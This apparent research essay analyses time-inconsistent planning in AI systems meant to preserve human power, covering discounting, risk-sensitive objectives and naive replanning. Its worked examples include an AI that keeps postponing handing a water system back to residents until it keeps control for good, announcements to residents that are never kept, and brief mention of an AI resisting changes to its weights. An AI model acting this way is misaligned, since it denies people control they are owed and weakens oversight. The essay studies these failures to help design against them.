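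The same difficulty arises in recent work on AI agents that serve several people. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel that Alice and Bob own together, from which each earns $3 million a year. If they expand it, each pays $1 million that year instead of earning anything, then earns $6 million in every later year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. They should expand at once if only Alice's discount factor counts, and never if only Bob's does.

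An AI that maximises the sum of their discounted earnings should wait exactly two years and then expand. The combined value, in millions of dollars, is

13.5 + 2 × (2/3)^k − 2.5 × (1/3)^k

if the expansion happens after k years. That gives 13 for expanding at once, 14 after one year, 14.11 after two and 14 again after three. Never expanding gives 13.5. Moving the expansion one year earlier helps Alice and hurts Bob, and it is worthwhile once Alice's weight is more than 2.5 times Bob's. Her weight doubles relative to his every year, so it passes that threshold in year 2.

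An AI that restarts both owners' weights each year never expands, because in year 2 it faces the same calculation as in year 0 and waiting two more years again looks best. To carry out the best plan, the AI has to remember how much time has passed, since the hotel looks the same in year 2 as it did at the start. Bahmani and colleagues prove that a strategy that counts steps is always enough, and that a computer can find the best one efficiently as long as the discount factors are not too close together. Strategies without memory do worse. Of the two that don't involve chance, never expanding is better. Expanding with a probability of 1/4 each year is worth 13.67 by the formula above, which is still below 14.11.

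Pitis proves a more general result. If an AI is rational under uncertainty, and is indifferent between two plans whenever everyone it serves is, then it must add up people's values with fixed weights. If it is also time-consistent, it must have a discount factor of its own. That factor must equal both Ana's and Ben's, which is impossible if theirs differ. This holds as long as the AI's values depend only on the current state and what it will do next. To avoid the conflict, Pitis proposes storing one extra number for each person or objective, which in effect records that person's or objective's current weight.

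The objectives can also belong to a single person. In Pitis's "Procrastinator's Peril", someone values play with a discount factor of 0.5 and work with a discount factor of 0.9. Working from today is worth 3.00, and playing today and working from tomorrow is worth 3.20. The same figures apply tomorrow, so the person would put off work again. An AI serving one person could likewise reverse its plans if it adds a short-term measure of human power to a long-term one.

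Pitis notes that the problem would disappear if one time preference were correct for everyone. Heitzig and Potham in effect assume this in their main formula, which applies γᵣ to all. That may be easier to justify for power than for welfare, because the AI isn't trying to satisfy anyone's taste for early rewards. But a shared γᵣ excludes life expectancy as a reason to treat people differently. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) studies how controllers should balance the interests of many agents. It lists agents' different temporal preferences among its open challenges and calls for "a richer welfare language" to express them.

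### An unknown risk that the future never arrives

AI developers often discount future benefits because of uncertainty rather than impatience. Moghimi and colleagues point out that a discount factor can account for the chance that a process will end at an unknown time. If the process has a 0.9 chance of surviving each period, a benefit three periods away has a 0.729 chance of arriving, and the weights are exponential.

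In 1998, the biologist Peter Sozou asked what happens when the risk is constant but unknown. The planner has to average over the possible risks. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* sets out the mathematics. A known risk λ per unit of time gives the weight e^(−λt). If the planner's belief about λ has the density (1/k)e^(−λ/k), then the average weight is

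∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

which is exactly the hyperbolic formula. Intuitively, a future that lasts a long time is probably one in which the risk was low, so each further period of delay costs less.

The averages for Ana and Ben can serve as a simpler case, in which an AI thinks the survival rate is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5 per period. The chance of reaching period 1 is then 0.7, and the chance of reaching period 2 is 0.53. The AI again chooses between reducing powerlessness by 0.10 in period 1 and by 0.14 in period 2, and again plans to wait.

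In period 1, though, the AI has learned something, since survival is evidence that the risk is low. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the survival rate is 0.9 rises from 0.5 to 0.45/0.7, or 0.643. The chance of surviving one more period is now

0.643 × 0.9 + 0.357 × 0.5 = 0.757

so the later reduction is worth 0.757 × 0.14 = 0.106. That is more than 0.10, and the AI keeps to its plan. An AI that reused the original 0.7 would get 0.098 and reverse.

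This holds for any belief about the risk. Let S(t) be the chance, seen from the start, that the future lasts until date t. At date k, an AI that updates correctly gives date t the weight S(t)/S(k). All the remaining weights have grown by the same factor, 1/S(k), and Lattimore and Hutter proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient for consistency. In the Tuesday choice, an AI with Sozou's beliefs would give Wednesday a weight of 2/3, value the 30 points at 20, and wait.

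Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, made this objection to Sozou's theory as an account of human behaviour. Their example is someone who decides in February to do a seven-hour tax return on April 1 instead of an eight-hour one on April 15, and then wants to postpone it when April comes. They argue that Sozou's theory "predicts just the opposite", because by April the risk seems lower and the person should be more determined not to delay. They are right that the theory can't explain the change of mind, but they go slightly too far, because the theory predicts no change. The relative weight of April 15 and April 1 is the same at both times, since the person in February already allowed for what reaching April would show. Patience about new choices does rise. In the example above, the factor for the next period goes from 0.7 to 0.757.

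A known risk that falls over time doesn't cause reversals either, as Dasgupta and Maskin note. An AI might expect the next decade to be more dangerous than later ones. Its weights would fall steeply at first and slowly afterwards, but the danger is tied to particular calendar years, so the relative weights of those years stay the same as they approach.

In 2001, the economist Martin Weitzman used similar mathematics to argue that governments should apply lower discount rates to more distant benefits. The danger comes from treating the averaged curve as a fixed rule. A government or an AI that restarts the same schedule every year ignores the evidence that each year of survival provides, and it can then reverse its plans. The remedy is to put the risk in the world model, where the AI will update it, instead of in the weights.

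The same remedy works for life expectancy. Suppose that Ana's and Ben's factors of 0.9 and 0.5 are their chances of surviving each period, and that benefits count only for people still alive. The best plan in period 0 then depends on who is alive in period 1. If both are alive, the AI should take the earlier reduction, worth 0.20 in total against 0.14 × 1.4 = 0.196. If only Ana is alive, it should wait. An AI that finds both alive and takes the earlier reduction is following its plan. If the factors instead express how much the AI cares about each person's future, the AI learns nothing in period 1 that justifies restoring Ben's influence, so switching to the earlier reduction is a real reversal.

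Dasgupta and Maskin attribute people's switching to uncertainty about when benefits will arrive. Suppose an AI with exponential weights and d = 0.5 can support one of two projects at a time. The smaller is worth 10 points and due in period 2, and the larger is worth 18 and due in period 3. Each has a 30 percent chance of finishing early, in period 1. At the start, the larger project is worth 4.3 and the smaller 3.3. If neither has finished by period 1, the larger is worth 18 × 0.25 = 4.5 and the smaller 10 × 0.5 = 5, so the AI should switch to the smaller. The larger project was attractive partly because it might finish early, and that chance has gone. Switching if neither finishes early is part of the best plan from the start, though an observer might mistake it for growing impatience.

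Dasgupta and Maskin think that evolution turned this sensible response into an urge, which leads people to choose badly when the timing of rewards is unusual. In its training environment, an AI could similarly learn a habit of switching, and then apply it where no project can finish early.

### Forecasts that get worse with distance

An AI can look impatient even if it gives all dates equal weight. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) models a planner that cares equally about all dates but sees distant events less clearly than near ones. The planner mentally simulates each option, which yields the true value u plus random noise whose variance, σₑ²t, grows in proportion to the delay t. The planner also knows that the values of such options are spread around a mean μ with variance σᵤ².

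A sensible planner doesn't take a noisy simulation at face value. It moves its estimate part of the way back towards the mean, and it moves further when there is more noise. If s is the result of the simulation, the best estimate is

μ + D(t) × (s − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1 + αt) and α = σₑ²/σᵤ²

If the mean is zero, the average estimate is D(t) × u. Someone who watched this planner's choices would conclude that it had hyperbolic weights.

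In the Tuesday choice with α = 1, the AI on Monday would on average estimate Tuesday's 16 points at 8 and Wednesday's 30 points at 10, and plan to wait. On Tuesday it sees the immediate 16 points exactly but still estimates Wednesday's 30 points at only 15 on average, so it takes the 16. These are the same numbers as with hyperbolic weights, but here the choice on Tuesday is a mistake by the AI's own standards, because it wants the larger total.

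This switch isn't a reversal, defined as a change without new information, because the AI's forecasts improved overnight. An observer who knows the true values can predict the switch, but the AI can't, because on Monday it has no reason to expect either of its estimates to rise. It therefore has no reason to bind itself to a plan, which would only stop it from using better forecasts later. Gabaix and Laibson consider this a possible reason why people seldom pay for devices that restrict their future choices. In *Intertemporal Choice*, a survey of the wider literature, Ericson and Laibson (2018) likewise stress that agents who put the present first don't always want commitment.

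Testers could distinguish the two cases by telling the AI the true scores. An AI with equal weights would then choose the 30 points on both days, while one with hyperbolic weights would still switch. Gabaix and Laibson cite a comparable result in monkeys. The monkeys acted as if they discounted rewards by 10 percent per second in an abstract task on a screen but showed very little discounting when the task resembled foraging.

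The hyperbolic shape depends on how the noise grows with distance. In a 2018 version of the paper, Gabaix and Laibson show that the weights are exponential only if the variance rises exponentially, an assumption they call heroic. They also show that noisy forecasts can hide distant harms. Suppose the average event is worth 1, α is 0.1, and a particular event will be worth −9. From ten periods away, the planner's average estimate of that event is −4. From 90 periods away the estimate is zero, and from further away the event looks beneficial. Positive weights could not have this effect on a single event, because they shrink a loss without changing its sign. An AI that forecasts human power decades ahead might therefore treat a disaster as an ordinary year until the disaster is close.

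### Weights learned from people

Developers might also take the weights from human behaviour, which often looks hyperbolic. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, found that much of this pattern may come from mistakes. They asked people to value delayed payments, and also immediate payments described in a complicated way, such as $50 "shrunk" 12 times by 4 percent. The correct answers for the immediate payments followed an exponential curve, but people showed almost the same hyperbolic pattern in both tasks. Fitting quasi-hyperbolic weights to the task without delays gave b = 0.85, which researchers would normally read as a bias towards the present. People who were confident in their answers about delayed payments discounted nearly exponentially. An AI that copied the average curve would therefore copy arithmetic errors, at least where money is concerned.

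An AI can take account of people's inconsistency without adopting it. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that infers someone's preferences while allowing that they may discount hyperbolically. Given a simulated person who went to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once, the program assigned a probability of 0.59 to their preferring the café. A program that ruled out inconsistency inferred that they preferred the doughnut shop. In Heitzig and Potham's framework, findings like these belong in the model of how people pursue their goals. The robot's own discount factor γᵣ is chosen separately and can stay constant however impulsive people are.

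### A planning window that moves forward

A rolling horizon, such as the next 25 years, moves forward with the present and can cause a different kind of reversal. Suppose an AI weights the current period and the next one equally and ignores later ones, so its weights are 1, 1, 0. It can secure a gain of 1 in period 1 or a gain of 3 in period 2.

In period 0, the window covers periods 0 and 1. The gain of 3 lies outside it, so the AI plans to take the gain of 1. In period 1, the window covers periods 1 and 2, so the AI compares 1 with 3 and decides to wait. The AI already had information about the gain of 3 in period 0, but its objective gave that gain no weight then.

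A planner with the window becomes more patient as the choice approaches, whereas a hyperbolic planner becomes less patient. Whether patience rises or falls depends on how the ratio of each weight to the one before it changes with distance. Under hyperbolic weights the ratio rises, so the planner is least patient about delays that start now. With the window, the ratio falls from 1 to 0, so the planner is least patient about a delay that would push a benefit past the window's edge.

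A reversal towards patience breaks the plan, even though it raises the total here. That matters if people have prepared for a gain in period 1. If the gain on offer grows each period, the AI will also keep putting it off for as long as the growth lasts.

A short window can do more damage without causing any reversal. In the handover example, handing over loses 14 points immediately and gains 10 in each later period. An AI that counts only two periods values handing over now at −14 + 10 = −4 and handing over in the next period at −14, so it plans never to hand over. It reaches the same conclusion in every period and never departs from its plan. With a window of three periods, handing over now is worth −14 + 20 = 6, and the AI does it immediately.

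*Welfarist Control Design* discusses rolling windows for the past, on the grounds that who received a resource ten years ago perhaps shouldn't affect who gets it today. A window on the future is harder to defend on principle, and developers mostly use one because longer searches take more computation. Many planning programs, including chess programs, reduce the effect of the cut-off by adding an estimate of what each position at the edge of the window is worth. If the AI in period 0 added such an estimate, it would count the 3 points that remain available after period 1 and would plan to wait from the start. With accurate estimates and equal or exponential weights on the periods beyond the edge, the window no longer causes reversals. With poor estimates, the AI's plans will change as distant periods come into view, as they do with noisy forecasts.

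## Reversals that occur even with exponential weights

A planner with exponential weights keeps its plans if it knows what each plan will bring. It may abandon them if outcomes are uncertain and its objective penalises uncertainty, as Heitzig and Potham's usually does. People can be inconsistent about risk as well as delay. *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models* (Shefrin, 2025) describes people who plan which risks they will accept tomorrow and then change their minds as events play out.

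### How ρ affects the ranking

Let D(t) = 2^(−ηP) be powerlessness in period t, and let S be the weighted sum of these terms in the formula for T. Long-term power is L = −log₂ E[S^ρ], where E is the expected value, so the AI tries to keep E[S^ρ] small. With ρ = 2, it prefers a certain S of 3, where S² is 9, to an equal chance of 2 or 4, where S² averages 10. With ρ = 1, it is indifferent between them. If nothing is uncertain, ρ makes no difference to the AI's choice, because S^ρ is smallest when S is.

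Heitzig and Potham don't settle on a value for ρ, but they note that only ρ = 1 satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines today's value as today's term plus the weighted expected value of tomorrow:

V(today) = D(today) + γᵣ × E[V(tomorrow)]

With this equation, a planner can ignore the past, which adds the same amount to every remaining plan.

That is no longer true when ρ = 2. Let a be the part of the sum that is already certain and x the part that is still uncertain. Then

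E[(a + x)²] = a² + 2a × E[x] + E[x²]

The first term is the same for every plan, but *a* also multiplies the average of *x*. If *a* is large, the AI mostly chooses the plan with the better average. If *a* is small, the last term matters more, and it penalises plans that could turn out very badly. When a period ends and the AI restarts its sum, *a* shrinks and the AI becomes more cautious.

### A gamble that looks better from a distance

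Heitzig and Potham don't discuss time inconsistency, but it follows from their formula. Suppose an AI serves five people, with γᵣ = 0.9, ρ = 2, and ξ = η = 1. If we ignore delay, a person who can attain any one of n goals adds 1/n to D. The numbers below are invented.

In period 0, a disaster leaves nobody with any choice, so D is 5. In period 1, each person has 20 options and D is 0.25. The AI must then choose between two plans for period 2:

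- **The certain option** gives three people 3 options each and two people 4 each, so D is 1.5.
- **The gamble** has an equal chance of giving everyone 18 options, so that D is 0.278, or only 2, so that D is 2.5.

Seen from period 0, the first two periods contribute 5 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 5.225, and period 2 has a weight of 0.81. Lower values are better:

Certain: (5.225 + 0.81 × 1.5)² = 41.47

Gamble: ½ × (5.225 + 0.81 × 0.278)² + ½ × (5.225 + 0.81 × 2.5)² = 41.13

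The AI plans to gamble. In period 1, it restarts the sum:

Certain: (0.25 + 0.9 × 1.5)² = 2.56

Gamble: ½ × (0.25 + 0.9 × 0.278)² + ½ × (0.25 + 0.9 × 2.5)² = 3.25

It now prefers the certain option, although everything has gone as expected and its weights are exponential. With ρ = 1, it would choose the gamble at both dates, because the gamble's average D of 1.39 is below 1.5.

The reversal occurs only if the starting conditions are bad enough. If D in period 0 were below about 3.1, the AI would prefer the certain option from the beginning. An AI that helps people recover from a crisis is therefore more likely to face this problem than one that works in steady conditions.

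Heitzig and Potham's rule for choosing actions leaves out even the current period, since it scores each action by L in the state that follows. In period 1, the robot therefore compares 1.5² = 2.25 with an average of 3.16 for the gamble, and leans towards the certain option. So in period 1 it would not behave in the way that L ranks highest in period 0.

With ρ above 1, a restart can only make the AI more cautious about a gamble like this one, because each period that passes takes a positive amount out of the sum. With ρ below 1, any change is toward less caution, which seems more dangerous. Suppose ρ is ½, the certain option has a D of 1, and the gamble has an equal chance of 0.1 or 2.2. The certain option is better from period 0, at 2.46 against 2.48, but the gamble is better from period 1, at 1.04 against 1.07. The AI would therefore plan to take the certain option at period 0 and switch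 to the gamble at period 1.

Planning further ahead makes the problem worse. Discounting shrinks a distant gamble but not the powerlessness people suffer today, so when the gamble is far enough away, the ranking depends on its average outcome. Moghimi and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of smooth objectives, attitudes to risk similarly fade as outcomes become more distant. An AI with ρ = 2 might therefore approve a risky plan for human power decades in advance, then reject it as the date approaches.

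Economists have known about this kind of inconsistency since at least the 1980s. They sometimes apply a curved function to a planner's discounted lifetime satisfaction to separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to time. *Equilibrium control theory for Kihlstrom–Mirman preferences in continuous time* (De Gennaro Aquino, Desmettre and colleagues, 2024) explains that the curve makes the planner inconsistent even with exponential discounting. *Temporal Risk Aversion and Asset Prices* (Van den Heuvel, 2008) notes that this happens when the planner ignores the past.

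With an exponential risk function, a planner can reverse its choice because discounting changes its aversion to risk. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) reports that the most common way to model risk uses an exponential function, such as e^(θS), where θ sets the aversion to risk. Past losses then multiply the value of every plan by the same factor, so ignoring them doesn't change how the plans rank. But discounting a loss by γ has the same effect as reducing θ to γθ, so a planner that restarts is more averse to a risk when it arrives than it was in advance. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) notes that the best decision rule can therefore change over time even if the environment stays the same.

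For example, let θ be 1 and γ be 0.5, and compare a certain loss of 1.3 with an equal chance of losing 0 or 2. Lower values are better. One period ahead, the gamble is better, at 1.86 against 1.92 for the certain loss. On the day, the certain loss is better, at 3.67 against 4.19 for the gamble. With a power such as S², discounting multiplies the value of every plan by the same amount, so it doesn't change their ranking. The reversal occurs in that case because the later calculation leaves out what has already happened.

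### Three repairs

A developer can avoid these reversals by setting ρ to 1, having the AI keep a record of past powerlessness, or applying the penalty for risk one period at a time. These methods don't all lead to the same choice. The table shows the results for the five people, with the better option at each date in bold.

| Rule | Period 0: certain | Period 0: gamble | Period 1: certain | Period 1: gamble |
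|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 2, sum restarted | 41.47 | **41.13** | **2.56** | 3.25 |
| ρ = 1 | 6.44 | **6.35** | 1.60 | **1.50** |
| ρ = 2, past recorded | 41.47 | **41.13** | 51.20 | **50.78** |
| ρ = 2, one period at a time | **6.44** | 6.67 | **1.60** | 1.85 |

**Setting ρ to 1** is the simplest repair. The 2025 version of Heitzig and Potham's objective was in effect this case, and they chose its form to keep the calculations manageable. Their newer proposal also depends on ρ = 1 in places. One safeguard has the AI plan as if it might some day become corrupted and work against human power, and they say the calculation requires ρ = 1.

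An AI with ρ = 1 still avoids some risks. With η = 1, it prefers a certain single bit of power in a period, where D is 0.5, to an equal chance of zero or two bits, where D averages 0.625. But it is indifferent to whether bad periods occur together. Suppose D is either 1 or 3 in each of two periods. One plan has an equal chance of two good periods or two bad ones, and another guarantees one of each, in a random order. With γᵣ = 0.9, both plans have an expected sum of 3.8, so the AI has no preference between them. With ρ = 2, the first plan scores 18.05 and the second 14.45, so the AI prefers the second, because lower scores are better.

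Van den Heuvel calls the second attitude temporal risk aversion and finds it plausible for consumers, because it counts against "a lifetime of misery". It is at least as plausible for human power, since such an AI is supposed to prevent lasting disempowerment. Raising η doesn't restore this attitude, because η changes each period's score separately. Even without it, the AI still counts every bad period, and ρ = 1 seems the best default unless developers think lasting losses deserve an extra penalty.

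**Recording the past** keeps the penalty. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add one number to the state, which they call the stock. Applied to powerlessness, the rule for updating it is

new stock = (old stock + D in the current period) / γᵣ

If the stock starts at zero, it is 5/0.9 = 5.56 when period 1 begins. The AI then adds 5.56 to the sum before squaring it. Both values in period 1 are the period 0 values divided by 0.81, so the ranking stays the same and the AI takes the gamble as planned.

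The method works in practice, at least in games. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a single agent to play Pong and used the stock to tell it which score to aim for. Moghimi and colleagues extend the method to non-exponential weights. In one of their examples, changing from exponential to hyperbolic weights led a risk-neutral agent to pick a nearer target and two risk-averse agents to pick more distant ones. So a developer can't tell what new weights will do without knowing the AI's attitude to risk.

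The stock makes planning harder. *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the best policy needs only the current state and the total reward so far, not the whole history. But that total can take any value in a continuous range, so a planner has to track many more situations or round the total off.

The stock also grows over time, because the AI divides it by γᵣ every period. After 20 periods, the disaster in period 0 counts as about 41, while a steady D of 0.25 from then on adds up to at most 2.5. The AI would by then be almost indifferent to risk. Van den Heuvel describes the same effect in consumers and avoids it by studying cases in which the future outweighs the past. With γᵣ = 0.9, that would require powerlessness to grow by about 11 percent per period, which would be undesirable.

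The AI also raises an ethical problem, because it takes more risks with the future of people who suffered in the past than with the future of people who have the same prospects but a happier history. The developer must decide when the record begins, and a replacement AI would have to inherit that record.

**Applying the penalty one period at a time** restores a recursion much like the Bellman equation:

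V(today) = D(today) + γᵣ × (E[V(tomorrow)^ρ])^(1/ρ)

The last factor turns an uncertain future into the certain value that the AI considers equally bad. For the gamble in period 2, that value is 1.78, which is worse than 1.5, so the AI prefers the certain option at both dates. Economists call this approach recursive utility. De Gennaro Aquino and colleagues compare it with two others that separate risk from time, and only recursive utility preserves consistency.

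The drawback is that the AI now cares when it learns an outcome, even if nobody can use the information. If the AI commits to the gamble, the value in period 0 is 6.67 if it learns the result in period 2 and 6.62 if it learns the result in period 1. It would therefore give up a little human power to learn the result sooner.

These measures are also harder to explain to the people who would have to approve them. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) calls them "typically hard to interpret", since they apply one penalty inside another instead of evaluating the total. They can also give different results from the objective they replace. For the exponential function, researchers get a recursion by keeping θ fixed where the exact formula has γθ. *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this can change the ranking of policies, though the recursion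 remains a workable substitute in some processes that are sure to end.

Only the first repair fits all of Heitzig and Potham's axioms. Under one of these axioms, L may depend only on the probability of each value of T, counting from the present. Using a record of the past violates that axiom, and so does a penalty that depends on when the AI learns an outcome. A developer who wants both ρ = 2 and time consistency would have to argue against the axiom.

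Consistency is also a weak reason to choose a particular recursive measure. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) constructs risk measures that make a given policy consistent, provided that no other policy is better in every respect. Developers could therefore find such a measure for many policies, including some that treat human power badly.

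## Naive replanning: acting on plans that will not be kept

A naive planner replans at every date, each time assuming that it will carry out the rest of the plan. Strotz noted that a consumer will start to follow the plan that is best today but won't necessarily continue with it. The planner therefore takes only the first step of each new plan, and the resulting sequence of actions may match none of the plans.

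In the handover example, returning the water supply to residents reduces human power by 14 points at once and adds 10 points in each later period. The AI gives all later periods half weight. The table shows what the AI calculates at the start of each period. A handover in the next period always scores higher than one further away.

| Current period | Hand over now | Hand over next period | Never | Plan |
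|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | **13** | 0 | Hand over in period 1 |
| 1 | 6 | **8** | 0 | Hand over in period 2 |
| 2 | 1 | **3** | 0 | Hand over in period 3 |
| 3 | −4 | −2 | **0** | Keep control |
| 4 | −9 | −7 | **0** | Keep control |
| 5 | −14 | – | **0** | Keep control |

In each of the first three periods, the AI rates waiting 2 points above handing over at once. Waiting halves the weight on the cost, which saves 7 points, and gives up one period of gains, which is worth 5 at half weight. By period 3, too few periods remain for any handover to be worth its cost, so the AI keeps control for good. The residents end with 0 points instead of the 36 they would have had from a handover in period 0. Yet in periods 0, 1 and 2, the AI itself rated handing over at once above never handing over.

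### A sincere plan and a bad forecast

None of this involves deception. If residents ask in period 0 when they will get control, the AI can answer "in period 1", and anyone who could inspect its internal plan would find the same date. But the AI will recalculate in period 1, when that period has full weight, and what happens then depends on the result. A naive planner doesn't predict that result because it assumes its later ranking will match its present one.

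The same mistake could distort the measurement of human power. In Heitzig and Potham's formula, a person's capability to attain a goal depends partly on what the robot will do later. Suppose a resident can attain some goal in the next period if and only if the handover takes place then. With γₕ = 0.9, an AI that treats its plan as a forecast would credit the resident with a capability of 0.9, when the true figure is 0 because the plan won't be kept. The formula uses the robot's actual later behaviour, so this error would arise only if a program used the plan instead.

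A naive planner can wrongly predict its later choices and still act as it would have with foresight. Suppose an AI has a training budget of 12 units to spend over three periods, and its score in each period is the logarithm of the amount spent. With the same weights as before, it spends 6 units in the first period and plans to spend 3 in each of the other two. In the second period, it instead spends 4 and leaves 2 for the third. An AI that foresaw this change would also have spent 6, 4 and 2. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, trace this result to a 1968 paper by Robert Pollak. They show that with other scores of the same general type, foresight does change how much people save.

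### When postponement never ends

Let c be the one-off cost of a handover, g the gain in each later period, and b the weight on later periods. Waiting one period reduces the weighted cost by (1 − b)c and gives up a gain worth bg. A naive AI that would like to hand over at some point therefore puts it off if

g / c < (1 − b) / b

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, derive the same condition for a person who can do a task at any time and benefits from it in every later period. If value also falls by a constant factor d each period, the right-hand side becomes (1 − bd)/(bd). In the handover example, g/c is 0.71 and the right-hand side is 1, so the AI waits. With a cost of 14, it would act only if the gain per period were at least 14 points when b is 0.5, 6 points when b is 0.7, or about 1.6 points when b is 0.9.

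The condition doesn't depend on the number of periods over which people would benefit. If the water system lasted for 1,000 periods instead of six, the AI would value an immediate handover at 4,981 points and a handover in the next period at 4,983. It would wait to gain those 2 points, and keep waiting until period 997, when it would give up. An immediate handover would have brought people 9,976 points.

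The cost may also rise while the planner waits. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin describe someone who must miss one of four Saturday films to write a report. The films get better each week, so the cost of missing one rises from 3 to 5, then 8, then 13. With b = 1/2, the person compares a cost of 3 now with 2.5 (half of 5) next week, and waits. The next comparisons are 5 with 4 and 8 with 6.5, so the person keeps waiting and misses the best film. A mild bias can have the same effect if there are enough chances to wait. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that for any b below 1, some schedule of costs and rewards brings the naive person's loss arbitrarily close to the largest loss possible.

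Immediate gains have the opposite effect and tempt a naive planner to act too soon. Suppose an AI can release a reserve once in any of four periods, for a gain of 3, 5, 8 or 13 points respectively. It plans to wait for the 13, but releases the reserve in the third period because 8 points now look better than 13 later at half weight. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016) prove in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* that a naive planner that only collects rewards always gets at least a fraction b of the best possible total, which limits the loss. The largest losses come from tasks like a handover, where the downside comes before the benefit.

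A wider choice of tasks can also cause delay. In an example from *Choice and Procrastination*, with b = 0.6 and d = 0.8, one task is free and brings 11 points in every later period, while another costs 40 points and brings 20 per period. The person does the free task at once. If the benefits double to 22 and 40, the person prefers the costly task but puts it off for ever, and never does either task. If the benefits double again, the person does the costly task at once. Making a goal more important can therefore cause delay or end it.

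The same can happen with a handover. Suppose the AI could arrange a basic handover that takes away 4 points at first and adds 5 in each later period. If this were the only option, the AI would do it in period 0, and people would gain 21 points in all. If the original, more thorough handover is also available, the AI spends periods 0 and 1 planning to do that one in the next period. It then settles for the basic one in period 2, and people gain 11 points. So a supervisor who asks for a better handover may only delay the basic one.

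Partial naivety can also cause these problems. Suppose the AI in the original example knows that it will favour the present in later periods but underestimates how much. It will actually give future periods a weight of 0.5. If it expects to use 0.6, it hands over in period 2, but if it expects to use 0.75, it never hands over. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan find that planners that underestimate their bias can do as badly as fully naive ones in the worst case.

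### How large the loss can grow

O'Donoghue and Rabin's early model covers a single task. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) extends the analysis to projects with many steps. It represents a project as a graph whose points are stages of progress and whose arrows are steps, each requiring some effort. The planner counts the effort of the next step in full and multiplies the effort of later steps by b. It chooses the route that appears to take the least total effort, takes one step and calculates again.

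In one example, with b = 1/2, the lowest-cost route has a total cost of 20, but its first step costs 16. The planner prefers a route with three steps of 8, because that route's perceived cost is 16, compared with 18 for the lowest-cost route. After the first step, it switches to a branch that costs 2 now and 16 later. Its total cost is then 26, more than the true cost of either route it compared at the start.

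The loss can grow exponentially with the number of stages. Suppose finishing a project costs 1 today, the cost rises by 90 percent with each delay, and waiting is free. With b = 1/2, finishing in the next period always seems to cost 5 percent less than finishing now, so the planner keeps waiting. After ten delays, finishing costs 613. The cost of a handover might rise this way if residents gradually lost the skills to run the water system.

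Kleinberg and Oren also prove a converse. If a graph allows losses that grow exponentially with its size, merging some neighbouring stages leaves a graph that contains a long chain of stages, each with a way to finish. They trace this pattern to a story by the economist George Akerlof, who kept deciding to post a package the next day and sent it only months later, when a friend offered to include it in a larger shipment. Reviewers of a project that an AI will manage could look for such chains. The result assumes that the planner must finish eventually, but the AI in the handover example can give up, which limits the loss to the benefits that people miss.

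A naive planner can also start a project and give up halfway. Suppose the first step takes 1 unit of effort, the second takes 4, and the reward that follows is worth 7. With b = 1/2, the planner initially counts the total effort as 3 and the reward as 3.5, so it begins. At the second step, it compares 4 with 3.5 and stops, having completed the first step for no reward. An AI that abandoned a handover at this stage might already have dismantled the old system, which could leave residents worse off than if it had never started.

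### Postponement in a planning program

Lamont and colleagues' simulated agent collected 792 points in the run where it kept postponing the large reward, while an agent that worked steadily towards that reward collected 33,000.

It isn't clear that hyperbolic weights caused this behaviour. Under the formula that Lamont and colleagues give, the large reward of 1,000 would have a weight of 0.1 if the agent started work at once. Over the ten steps that the agent looked ahead, starting at once was worth about 101 points and starting one step later about 90, so the agent should have started. If the large reward had been 200, the two values would have been 21.1 and 21.7, and postponing would have looked better at every step. The apparent mislabelling of the settings or errors in the agent's search might explain the mismatch. The run illustrates naive planning well, but it is weak evidence about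 when a naive planner will procrastinate.

Another run by Lamont and colleagues shows that an agent can change its behaviour without breaking its plan. The agent, whose weights depended on its age, took small rewards for about 100 steps, then alternated between small and large ones, and finally pursued only the large ones. It collected 15,412 points, and they found no inconsistent actions.

These results don't carry over directly to agents built on language models, which don't usually choose actions by applying an explicit list of weights. Testers could still have such an agent rank the same dated plans on two different dates, since this doesn't require knowing its weights.

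### Supervising a naive planner

Naivety has one advantage for supervisors. O'Donoghue and Rabin observe that naive people never worry about choosing something tomorrow that they would dislike today, so they see no reason to restrict their later choices. Similarly, a naive AI wouldn't try to protect its plans by resisting a change to its weights. Suppose that in period 0 the developers propose to weight all periods equally from period 1 on. The AI already expects to hand over in period 1, so it would expect the change to make no difference. The change would actually make the AI keep to its plan, since with equal weights in period 1 a handover is worth 26 at once and 16 a period later. The AI might still resist for other reasons, such as a belief that the developers would also change its goals.

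The disadvantage is that residents can't rely on what the AI tells them about later control. They might train staff for period 1, and again for period 2, because of its sincere announcements. A track record helps only a little, because the AI breaks just three promises before it stops making them. Supervisors would learn more by using a copy of the AI to simulate its behavior in later periods than by asking it about its plans.

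Supervisors can sometimes recognise a naive planner from its actions alone. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, someone must do a task on one of three dates. Doing it on the first date loses no points and later earns 1. Doing it on the second loses 5 and later earns 8, and doing it on the third loses 1 and earns nothing. With b = 1/2, a naive person skips the first date, planning to do the task on the second, but then puts it off again until the third. A time-consistent planner that knew the options would never choose the third date.

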